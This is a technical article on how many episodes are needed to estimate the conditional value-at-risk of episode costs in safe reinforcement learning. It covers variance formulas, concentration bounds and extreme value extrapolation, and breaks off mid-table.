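# Can learned systems estimate the tail risks that safe reinforcement learning constraints depend on?

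## What a tail constraint asks of a learned policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that turns each situation into an action or a set of probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end point. At every step the system receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking, for example one point for every step a robot spends inside a forbidden zone. The episode cost, C, is the sum of the costs of all the steps in an episode. Because starting states differ and the environment is partly random, C varies between episodes, so a policy has a distribution of episode costs.

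The designer wants the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep cost within a limit d. The standard version limits the average cost, requiring E[C] ≤ d. Some methods instead limit the average cost of the worst outcomes, the tail of the distribution. For a learned policy, these methods must rely on an estimate of that tail average, which the system has usually learned from few bad episodes, so the policy's safety depends on how accurate the estimate is.

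### What a limit on the average lets through

A policy can meet a limit of 25 on average cost while exceeding 25 in nearly every episode. If its cost is 26 in 96% of episodes and 0 in the rest, its average is 24.96. A policy with a cost of 2,500 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the others also passes, with an average of exactly 25. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give a milder example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, where 90 episodes at cost 0 and 10 at cost 100 average 10, well inside the limit, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. The usual training method cannot correct for this because it adjusts a penalty on cost according to the gap between the average and the limit, so two policies with the same average receive the same penalty however differently their costs are spread. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization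 for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that a limit on expected cost ensures compliance only on average and that violations can still be frequent.

Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots, and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes with a cost limit of 25. The average cost over the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average over all episodes was also above 25, so those policies would have failed a check of the mean as well. The exception was constrained policy optimization on one task, which would have passed that check with an average of 19, even though its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

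Work on language models has the same gap. Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then limits the expected harm score. An episode here is one answer to one prompt. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that this limit guarantees nothing about rare, severely harmful answers, such as a leak of private data. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that earlier work relaxed a limit on every possible response to a limit on the expected cost because the stricter problem is hard to solve with neural networks.

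### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Tail constraints sit between a limit on the average and a limit on every episode. They need a tail fraction α, the share of worst outcomes under consideration: α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost that a policy exceeds in at most that fraction of episodes:

VaR(α) = the smallest η such that P(C > η) ≤ α

Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that the limit VaR(α) ≤ d is equivalent to P(C > d) ≤ α. It controls how often the cost C exceeds d, but not by how much.

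Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) takes in the size of the excess. It is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, or in symbols the average of VaR over all the smaller tail fractions:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

Banks use the same measure for trading losses and call it expected shortfall. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) proved that the two names refer to one quantity and that it never falls as α shrinks.

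There is a second way to write CVaR, and algorithms mostly use this one. It comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(C − η, 0)] }

CVaR is the minimum over η of η + E[(C − η)⁺]/α, where the expectation is the average overshoot above the threshold η, counting episodes below it as zero. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(C > η)/α times that amount. The two effects balance where P(C > η) equals α, which is at VaR. The minimisation therefore gives both CVaR and VaR, without requiring VaR beforehand. With sampled episodes, the sample average of the overshoot replaces the expectation.

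A small distribution shows both measures at work.

| Episode cost | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 200 | 1% |

The mean is 0.6 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.1. At α = 5%, VaR is the smallest cost exceeded in at most 5% of episodes. The cost exceeds 0 in 10% of episodes and exceeds 10 in 4%, so VaR is 10. CVaR is the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes, made up of 1% at 200, 3% at 50 and 1% at 10, so it is (2 + 1.5 + 0.1) / 0.05 = 72. The Rockafellar-Uryasev expression gives the same value at its minimum, which is at η = 10, the VaR. It equals 82 at η = 0 and 80 at η = 50.

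The tail included only part of the probability at cost 10. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, stress this point because many people take CVaR to be the plain average of the costs beyond VaR. Here that average is wrong whether it counts only costs above 10, which gives 87.5, or also includes every episode at 10, which gives 41. The mistake is easy to make in reinforcement learning, where costs are often whole numbers with many ties.

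If the worst cost rises from 200 to 2,000, VaR stays at 10, while CVaR rises from 72 to 432. Sarykalin and colleagues see advantages in both measures. Because VaR does not react to the far tail, bad estimates of that tail do not affect it, whereas CVaR gives an adequate picture only when the extreme losses are estimated correctly. The size of the worst outcomes usually matters for a safety limit, which favors CVaR. CVaR is also the stricter limit because it is never below VaR or the mean, so a policy that truly satisfies CVaR(α) ≤ d satisfies the other two limits at the same d.

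From here on, high costs are bad, the tail is the upper tail, and α is the fraction of episodes in it. Other papers use different conventions. Rockafellar and Uryasev use a confidence level β, so their β = 0.95 is α = 0.05 here. Similarly, in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), CVaR at level α covers the worst 1 − α of episodes. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, work with rewards, where low values are bad, so their tail is the lower one and a maximum replaces the minimum in the formula. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use both level conventions. Their definition averages the worst α of costs, but the formula for their learned estimate averages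 all costs above the α quantile. With α = 0.05 and the distribution in the table, the definition gives 72 and the formula gives 4.3.

### The estimate that stands in for CVaR

The limit CVaR(α) ≤ d applies to the policy's true cost distribution, which nobody observes, so training uses a substitute. McCarthy and colleagues, for instance, compute CVaR from the output of a cost critic, a learned model that predicts the distribution of future cost from a given state and action. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate policies more directly, by running 100 episodes and averaging the costs of the ten with the highest cost.

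The true CVaR equals the estimate plus an error, so the policy is within the limit d only if the error is no larger than d minus the estimate. If the estimate is 20 and the limit is 25, the error can be at most 5. Formal guarantees often don't cover this error. Tangri and Calliess prove bounds on how far a training update can overshoot their constraint, but state that the bounds exclude the error in estimating costs from sampled runs, as did those of the method they extend.

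That leaves three questions about the estimate. How much data does it need before it can be meaningfully compared with d? How can anyone test it when the outcomes that would prove it wrong are rare? And what happens to its accuracy when a training algorithm optimises a policy against it? Ordinary sampling error can make the estimate too high or too low, but a search for policies with low estimated risk tends to select those whose risk is underestimated.

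### What a checkable claim has to fix

"This policy is safe in the tail" is not yet a claim that data could contradict. A checkable version fixes six things.

- The quantity. Cost critics commonly predict discounted cost, in which later steps count for less, whereas an evaluation adds up the raw costs. The difference can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 0.7% of one at the start, and a policy that breaks a rule on each of 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 100. There is also a choice between the CVaR of the whole episode and a nested version that applies the risk measure afresh at every step. Muni and colleagues point out that the nested version need not match any tail average of the episode total.
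- The tail fraction α, with its convention.
- The policy, as one frozen version. That includes how it picks actions. Tetteh and Fleming test each policy with its deterministic average action, while during training a policy often samples its actions at random, and the two can have different tails. A further round of training produces a different policy.
- The population of episodes. For a robot this means the distribution of starting states and layouts, and for a language model the distribution of prompts. A CVaR of 20 on one set of prompts is no evidence about a set with more hostile users in it.
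- The horizon. Costs accumulate, so a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps and a limit of 10 over 400 steps are different requirements. Both are in use, on versions of the same benchmark tasks.
- The tolerated error: how far the true CVaR may lie above the stated figure, and with what confidence. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, four out of five training runs met the limit of 25 and the fifth came out at 28.3. Each figure is an average of ten episodes. Without a stated tolerance there is no saying whether 28.3 is a breach or noise, and the same doubt hangs over a run that came out at 22.

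Someone else can check a claim that has all six parts, such as "For this frozen policy, acting deterministically, on layouts from this generator, over episodes of 1,000 steps, the CVaR at α = 5% of undiscounted episode cost is at most 25, with 95% confidence."

### When failures are rarer than α

The choice of α deserves more care than it usually gets, because a poor choice can defeat the constraint's purpose. Suppose a policy causes a failure of cost 100 in 0.1% of episodes and costs nothing otherwise. The mean cost is 0.1. At α = 5%, VaR is 0, since far fewer than 5% of episodes cost anything. Failures make up one fiftieth of the worst 5% of episodes and the rest cost nothing, so CVaR is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2.

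That is the mean divided by α. For any cost that cannot go below zero, CVaR(α) is at most E[C]/α, as Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) state in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*. The bound follows from setting η = 0 in the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression. It becomes an equality when the probability of a nonzero cost is α or less, because all the cost then falls inside the tail. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove the matching result for returns in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, under the heading "Rare failures make CVaR a mean".

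In that regime, the limit CVaR(α) ≤ d is the same as E[C] ≤ αd, so it constrains only the average cost, with a smaller bound. At α = 5%, CVaR is 2 for a failure that costs 100 once in a thousand episodes, 10,000 once in a hundred thousand, or 2 once in twenty. The constraint does not distinguish between these cases, even if the designer regards the 10,000 as a catastrophe and the 2 as a nuisance.

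The regime occurs in real measurements. At α = 10%, CVaR cannot exceed ten times the mean. On a navigation task called PointPush1, one of Tetteh and Fleming's methods had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204, which is at that maximum, allowing for rounding in the mean. Nearly all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes, so a mean limit of 2.5 would have caught everything that CVaR did. On another task, PointButton1, the same method had a mean of 99 and a CVaR of 397, a ratio of 4, so the two measures gave different information there. Bourigault and colleagues found the rare-failure case in a language-model workflow that reviews answers to financial questions, where one of the models made errors on many questions less than 10% of the time, too rarely to fill the tail.

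The problem remains if a policy often incurs minor costs and very occasionally a disaster. CVaR is then no longer exactly a rescaled mean, but a disaster with probability below α still contributes only its probability times its size, divided by α.

A smaller α changes the picture for the policy that fails once in a thousand episodes:

| α | VaR | CVaR | Share of the tail that consists of failures |
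|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 5% | 0 | 2 | 2% |
| 1% | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 100% |

CVaR measures how severe failures are only when α is as low as the failure rate. The choice of α should therefore depend on how often the failures the constraint is meant to control occur, and the customary 5% or 10% will often be too large.

If all failures have the same size L, larger than d, then CVaR(α) ≤ d holds exactly when the failure probability is at most αd/L, so a designer can choose α to match the failure rate they will tolerate. With d = 25 and L = 100, α = 5% allows failures in up to 1.25% of episodes, and lowering that to 0.1% requires α = 0.4%. In this case, though, it would be simpler to limit the failure frequency or the mean directly. CVaR is most useful when failures differ in size and α is small enough that the tail contains little besides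 failures. But a small α requires more data, because at α = 0.1% a thousand episodes contain, on average, only one from the tail.

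## How many episodes a direct tail estimate needs

The simplest way to estimate CVaR is to freeze the policy, run it for N independent episodes and average the costs of the worst αN. With α = 1% and N = 1,000, the estimate is the mean cost of the ten worst episodes. The method requires no model of the cost distribution. Banks use it too, under the name historical simulation.

### The variance of the estimate

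The Rockafellar-Uryasev expression gives the variance in a few lines. The estimate is the minimum over η of

η + (1/(αN)) × Σ max(Cᵢ − η, 0)

where Cᵢ is the cost of episode i. Near its minimum this expression is almost flat in η, so a small error in locating VaR barely changes the result, and for large N the true VaR can stand in for the estimated one. What remains is a constant plus the average of N independent overshoots, Y = max(C − VaR, 0), divided by α. The variance of the estimate is therefore about Var(Y)/(α²N).

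An episode lands in the tail with probability α. Let m be the average overshoot of the tail episodes, which equals CVaR minus VaR, and let s² be the variance of their costs. Then:

E[Y] = αm

E[Y²] = α(s² + m²)

Var(Y) = α(s² + m²) − α²m² = α(s² + (1 − α)m²)

Dividing by α²N gives

Var(estimate) ≈ (s² + (1 − α)m²) / (αN)

If the VaR were known and the number of episodes beyond it were fixed, the variance would be s²/(αN). The other term arises because the number of episodes beyond the true VaR varies from batch to batch. Both terms have αN in the denominator, so the effective sample size is αN, the expected number of tail episodes. At α = 0.1%, a batch of 100,000 episodes estimates CVaR about as precisely as 100 observations estimate an ordinary average.

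Tangri and Calliess derive the same scaling for CVaR constraints in reinforcement learning. The variance relative to the squared value is proportional to 1/(αN) for both the constraint and the gradient used in training. They prefer a constraint built from the mean and variance of the cost, whose relative variance depends on how many episodes have any cost. This constraint is steadier at small α but stricter than the limit it replaces. In one of their tests, policies settled at violation rates between a quarter and half of what the limit allowed.

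### Light and heavy tails

Suppose episode costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. At any α, the overshoot beyond VaR is also exponential with mean 1, so m and s² are both 1 and the variance of the CVaR estimate is (2 − α)/(αN). CVaR itself is ln(1/α) + 1. At α = 1%, CVaR is 5.61, and estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 630 episodes. At α = 0.1%, CVaR is 7.91, and the same relative precision takes about 3,200 episodes.

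A 10% standard error is a reasonable target for a limit of 25. If the true CVaR were exactly 25, an estimate of 20 or less would be at least two standard errors too low, which happens about 2% of the time if errors are roughly normal. But 630 episodes contain only about six from the 1% tail, and 3,200 contain about three from the 0.1% tail. A large-sample formula is unreliable with three observations, so these episode counts are best treated as minimums.

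Heavy tails need far more data. The shape parameter ξ describes how heavy a tail is: it is zero for exponential decay and positive when the probability of exceeding a cost x falls like a power, x^(−1/ξ). It belongs to the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for extrapolating tails. If costs beyond VaR follow an exact power law, then m = ξ × CVaR and s² = ξ² × CVaR²/(1 − 2ξ), so the relative variance is

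ξ² × (1/(1 − 2ξ) + 1 − α) / (αN)

For small α this matches the result of Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*. Setting it to 0.01, for a 10% standard error, gives these sample sizes:

| Tail of the cost distribution | Episodes at α = 1% | Episodes at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 630 | 3,200 |
| Power law, ξ = 0.2 | 1,060 | 10,700 |
| Power law, ξ = 1/3 | 4,400 | 44,000 |
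| Power law, ξ = 0.4 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| Power law, ξ = 0.45 | 22,000 | 223,000 |
| Power law, ξ ≥ 0.5 | no finite number | no finite number |

The last row follows from the factor 1 − 2ξ, which reaches zero at ξ = 1/2. The variance of the tail involves the integral of x² times the density, and the density falls like x^(−1/ξ − 1), so the integral converges only if ξ is below 1/2. CVaR is finite as long as ξ is below 1. Between 1/2 and 1, the estimate still converges to the right value but has no finite standard error, so a standard error computed from the data is meaningless even though it is a finite number.

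In most safe reinforcement learning tasks, an episode has a maximum cost, such as one point per step for 1,000 steps, so the variance is finite. But if the observed costs lie far below that maximum and follow a power law over the range the sample covers, the estimate behaves like one from a heavy-tailed distribution until N is large enough to include episodes near the maximum.

### How wide the errors are in simulation

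Danielsson and Zhou tested how well this theory holds at realistic sample sizes. They drew independent losses from Student-t distributions, whose true VaR and CVaR can be calculated, and estimated both from each sample. They repeated this 20 million times per setting to measure the extreme quantiles of the estimates as well as their spread. The table gives their results at α = 1%, with each estimate divided by the true value, so 1 is exact. The intervals contain 99% of the estimates.

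| N | ξ | VaR: standard error | VaR: 99% interval | CVaR: standard error | CVaR: 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.72 to 1.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 to 1.82 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 3.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.82 to 1.29 | 0.12 | 0.75 to 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.74 to 1.51 | 0.31 | 0.59 to 2.27 |
| 12,500 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.94 to 1.07 | 0.03 | 0.92 to 1.10 |
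| 12,500 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.84 to 1.31 |

For ξ = 0.4, the variance formula predicts standard errors of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.09, almost exactly what the simulations show. For ξ = 0.2, it slightly underestimates them at the smaller sample sizes. But the standard error doesn't show how lopsided the errors are. With 1,000 episodes and ξ = 0.4, a policy whose true CVaR is 42 has about a 0.5% chance of producing an estimate below 25, while an overestimate can be more than twice the true value.

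CVaR is less accurate than VaR in every row. The theory explains this too: the relative variance of VaR is about ξ²/(αN), and that of CVaR is larger by a factor of 2(1 − ξ)/(1 − 2ξ). This factor is never below 2, and it rises from 2.7 at ξ = 0.2 to 6 at ξ = 0.4, where a CVaR estimate needs six times as many episodes as an equally precise VaR estimate. Yamai and Yoshiba reached a similar conclusion in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (2002). They simulated losses from stable distributions, a family that runs from the normal to very heavy tails. The two measures were about equally accurate for near-normal losses, but CVaR became much less accurate than VaR as the tail grew heavier.

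The accuracy ranking of VaR and CVaR depends on comparing them at the same α. Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in an earlier version of *Why risk is so hard to measure*, compared CVaR at α = 2.5% with VaR at α = 1%, the pair that matters for bank regulation. At these levels, CVaR uses 2.5 times as many tail observations, and in theory it is more accurate when ξ is below 1/6. In their simulations, it was also slightly more accurate at ξ = 0.25 with 300 observations, with a standard error of 0.19 against 0.21 for VaR.

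The 2017 paper also reports that the estimators need half a century of daily data, or 12,500 trading days, to reach their asymptotic properties, meaning the behavior that large-sample theory predicts. This figure is not a threshold for acceptable accuracy. As the table shows, the CVaR estimate at that sample size can still be 16% too low or 31% too high when ξ = 0.4, while a much smaller sample might be enough when ξ = 0.2. A simulator can also produce 12,500 episodes far faster than a stock market produces 12,500 days. At α = 1%, those days contain 125 tail observations, and that is the number that carries over to learned policies. At α = 0.1%, collecting 125 tail observations takes 125,000 episodes.

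On real stock returns from 1926 to 2014, Danielsson and Zhou again found CVaR less accurate than VaR for samples of 1,000 and 5,000 days, but more accurate for samples of 300 days, with a standard error of 0.16 against 0.21 for VaR. They did not know the true values, so they measured the spread by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the estimate on data resampled from the original sample. Resampled data cannot contain a loss larger than the largest one observed, so with three tail observations in 300, the bootstrap probably understates the uncertainty of CVaR. Bootstrapping a policy's worst few episodes has the same problem.

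The plain estimate is also biased, falling below the true CVaR on average, because it is the minimum of a sample average and the expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values. García-Risueño (2025), in *Historical Simulation Systematically Underestimates the Expected Shortfall*, measured this bias at α = 2.5% with distributions fitted to two stocks and two bonds, drawing half a million synthetic datasets for each sample size. The average estimate rose steadily with sample size before levelling off. For the bond he describes in detail, it was still far from its final value when there were fewer than 100 observations. Once samples reach a few hundred, the bias matters less than the random error. In the 2016 simulations at the same α, the average estimate from 300 observations was within about 1% of the truth, although single estimates had standard errors of 19% to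 38%.

All these results assume independent observations, and overlapping windows cut from one long operating log are not independent. When windows span H days and start one day apart, one bad day appears in H windows and looks like H separate tail events. Danielsson and Zhou's 2016 analysis shows that, for sums of daily losses, this overlap makes the variance of both tail estimates H times what N independent windows would give. The effective sample size therefore falls from αN to αN/H.

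### Guarantees that hold at any sample size

The variance formula is an approximation, and its inputs s² and m must come from the same few tail episodes as the estimate. Concentration inequalities avoid both problems and give a margin that covers the error with a stated probability at every N, but they require assumptions about how large costs can get. A claim that CVaR is at most 25 "with 95% confidence" needs an upper bound of this kind.

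Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved one for costs that lie between known limits a and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR exceeds the estimate by no more than

(b − a) × √(5 ln(3/δ) / (αN))

The bound again depends on the effective sample size αN, but it uses the full range of possible costs instead of the spread of the tail. Wang and Gao (2010) sharpened Brown's result for estimates that are too high, but still required a known range. Brown's upper bound also requires a continuous cost distribution. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, point out that the argument fails for all-or-nothing outcomes, which is a problem for safe reinforcement learning because costs there are often counts of violations. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed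 bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) gives a similar bound without the continuity condition.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) took another route that also allows discrete costs. Their published paper stated that the upper bound did not depend on the maximum cost b. Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrected this: the bound does without the minimum cost, but the maximum has to be known. It can be written in a form that appears in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026). With ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

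CVaR(α) ≤ (ε/α) × b + (1 − ε/α) × (sample CVaR at α − ε)

In effect, the bound assumes that the sample missed a fraction ε of all episodes and that each of them had the maximum cost, b. If ε is at least α, those episodes could make up the whole tail, and the bound equals b regardless of the data. At 95% confidence, getting ε below α takes more than ln(20)/(2α²) episodes, which is about 15,000 at α = 1% and 1.5 million at α = 0.1%.

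The exponential example shows how many episodes the guarantees require. We truncate the distribution at 20, which removes a probability of about two in a billion, and seek a 95% upper bound that is typically no more than 10% above the true CVaR at α = 1%.

| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Variance formula with a normal approximation | 1,700 |
| *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* | 490,000 |
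| *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms* | 1.2 million |
| Brown | 2.6 million |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 11 million |

The guarantee that needs the fewest episodes, from *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020), replaces the cost range under the square root with CVaR itself, which is smaller. The unknown CVaR then appears on both sides of the inequality, so a user has to solve for it. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound needs the most episodes here because its margin grows like 1/α rather than 1/√α. At α = 10%, however, it needs 430,000 episodes, fewer than the 750,000 for Brown's bound. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) describes Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound as state of the art, but that is poor guidance at small α.

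Even the guarantee that needs the fewest episodes needs nearly 300 times as many as the approximation. Part of the gap exists because the proofs use loose bounds. The rest exists because we cannot rule out rare episodes at the maximum cost until the sample is large enough to have contained some. The number of episodes required therefore depends heavily on the choice of b. If we know only that a 1,000-step episode can cost at most 1,000, Brown's requirement grows by a factor of 2,500, to about 6.5 billion episodes.

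Without a maximum cost, a guarantee needs some other limit on the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers unbounded costs with light tails. For heavy tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes a bounded moment and uses an estimator that truncates extreme values. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) assumes only that a moment of order 1 + λ is finite, for λ up to 1, and gives an error bound that shrinks like N^(−λ/(1+λ)). Halving the bound takes the usual four times the data when λ = 1, eight times when λ = 1/2, and 32 times when λ = 1/4. These bounds also depend on the moment's size, which nobody can verify from a sample that lacks the extremes.

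### Why a better algorithm cannot avoid the cost

Finding a policy with a good CVaR is harder than estimating the CVaR of a fixed policy, and Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how fast any algorithm can do it. Their measure is regret, which is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy in use, summed over K episodes. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every algorithm has some problem with S states and A actions where its expected regret is at least proportional to √(SAK/α). Reducing the average gap to Δ therefore takes on the order of SA/(αΔ²) episodes. The constant in the proof is small, so the result shows how data requirements scale but doesn't give a practical episode count.

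The proof compares two options that look alike but differ in the tail. If α = 1% and the failure cost is 1, an option that fails in 1% of episodes has a CVaR of 1, and one that fails in 0.9% has a CVaR of 0.9. The failure rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, and the standard error of an observed failure rate shrinks to that size after about 10,000 episodes, 100 of which are in the tail. With far fewer episodes, no method of analysis can reliably tell the two options apart from their outcomes.

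The nested, step-by-step version of CVaR needs more data. For a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that the number of samples needed grows like 1/α², so halving α quadruples the data instead of doubling it. This closes a gap left by *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025), whose upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of 1/α for small α. A learner without such a simulator has to reach states by acting, so it needs more episodes when some states are rarely reached. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on the number of episodes that is inversely proportional both to α and to the probability of reaching the hardest state.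 These theorems all concern problems with finitely many states and actions, and neural-network policies have no comparable guarantees.

### When no failure has occurred

Counting αN tail episodes overstates the evidence if most of them are harmless. In the earlier example, a policy fails in 0.1% of episodes, with a cost of 100 for each failure and zero otherwise. At α = 5%, 2,000 episodes contain 100 tail episodes but on average only two failures. The relative standard error of CVaR is therefore 71%, not the 10% or so one might expect from 100 observations. The effective sample size here is the expected number of failures, so getting to 10% takes about 100,000 episodes.

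With 1,000 episodes, this policy has a 37% chance of showing no failures. The plain estimate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the least informative sample appears to give the most precise estimate.

N independent episodes without a failure still give a valid upper bound on the true failure probability p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/N, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. This 95% upper bound is called the rule of three. A thousand clean episodes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

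Turning this into a bound on CVaR requires knowing the largest cost b that a failure can have. Since CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, it is at most 3b/(αN). For b = 100, α = 1% and 1,000 clean episodes, the bound is 30, so these episodes are not enough to show that the policy meets a limit of 25, even though its estimated CVaR is zero. Showing that takes about 1,200 clean episodes, or 12,000 if either α is 0.1% or a failure can cost 1,000. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound, which has to work for every possible sample, would require about 240,000 clean episodes for b = 100 and α = 1%.

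Allowing one failure raises the number of episodes needed from about 1,200 to about 1,900, because the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after one failure is about 4.7/N. The tester has to choose that allowance in advance, because planning for zero failures and then extending the run after a failure gives a bad policy extra chances to pass.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate itself to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough for roughly 96 deaths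 at the human rate. The calculation assumes a constant death rate, so it applies to one version of the driving software. If an update changes how the car drives, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the new version's death rate.

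## Extrapolating past the largest observed costs

A thousand episodes contain on average one from the worst 0.1%, but fifty from the worst 5%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events such as floods, uses those fifty to estimate how fast the probability of exceeding a given cost falls as that cost rises, then extends the curve past the largest observed cost. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use it because averaging the worst few outcomes is unstable when α is tiny, and because the most extreme outcomes may not have happened yet. They refit the curve throughout training, but the calculation is easier to follow for one fixed policy.

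### The theorem and its limits

Fix a threshold u and keep only the episodes that cost more. The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, describes how far those episodes go beyond u. For a wide class of cost distributions, the excess C − u comes to follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) as u rises towards the highest possible cost:

P(C − u > x | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ = 0, the right-hand side is exp(−x/σ). The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess and depends on the threshold u, but the limiting shape ξ is the same for every threshold. Formally, the largest difference between the two sides, over all x, shrinks to zero as u rises.

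The theorem covers distributions whose sample maximum, after suitable shifting and rescaling, converges to a limiting distribution as the sample grows. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, note that all common continuous distributions qualify. Counts of violations are discrete, and some standard count distributions, such as the Poisson, do not qualify. The GPD may still be a workable approximation when costs run into the hundreds and ties are rare.

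The theorem describes a limit, so it gives no bound on the error at any threshold a tester might use. Convergence can be very slow. For a normal distribution the limit is ξ = 0, but a GPD fitted to normal data has a negative ξ at every practical threshold, as Belzile and Davison (2026) point out in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*. The theorem also guarantees only that the absolute difference between the GPD and the true distribution of exceedances shrinks. If 5% of episodes exceed u and α is 0.1%, VaR is the cost that 2% of those episodes exceed. If the fitted curve is off by one percentage point there, the true share could be 1% or 3%.

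### From exceedances to CVaR

The peaks-over-threshold method turns the theorem into an estimate in four steps.

1. Choose a threshold u below the VaR of interest, and count the k episodes out of N that exceed it.
2. Subtract u from the cost of each of those episodes.
3. Fit ξ and σ to the k excesses by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed excesses most probable. Standard software does this numerically.
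4. Compute r = (k/N)/α, the ratio of the share of episodes above the threshold to the tail fraction, and put it into the formulas:

VaR(α) = u + (σ/ξ) × (r^ξ − 1)

CVaR(α) = VaR(α) + (σ + ξ × (VaR(α) − u)) / (1 − ξ)

The first formula comes from setting the share of exceedances beyond VaR to 1/r and solving for the cost. The second relies on the fact that excesses above any higher threshold v also follow a GPD, with the same ξ and scale σ + ξ(v − u). The mean of a GPD is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so setting v to VaR and adding the mean excess to VaR gives CVaR. When ξ = 0, VaR is u + σ ln r and CVaR is VaR + σ. The mean is infinite for ξ of 1 or more, and the CVaR estimate grows without bound as the fitted ξ approaches 1 from below.

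In large samples the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k. Belzile and Davison warn that the usual normal approximation can be poor with few exceedances and that the fitted parameters can be badly biased. They suggest using at least 20 exceedances for fitting.

An example shows how imprecise an estimate from 20 can be. Suppose 5% of episodes exceed the threshold and costs are measured from it, so u = 0. Suppose also that the GPD holds exactly, with σ = 1 and ξ = 0.2. At α = 0.1%, r is 50 and 50^0.2 is 2.187, so VaR is 5.93 and CVaR is 5.93 + 2.187/0.8, or about 8.7. The table shows how this CVaR changes when the fitted ξ is one standard error too low or too high and the scale is exactly right. The last two columns give the standard error of the whole CVaR estimate, first for the fit and then for plain averaging.

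| Exceedances | Episodes | Standard error of ξ | CVaR, ξ too low | CVaR, ξ too high | Standard error, fit | Standard error, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
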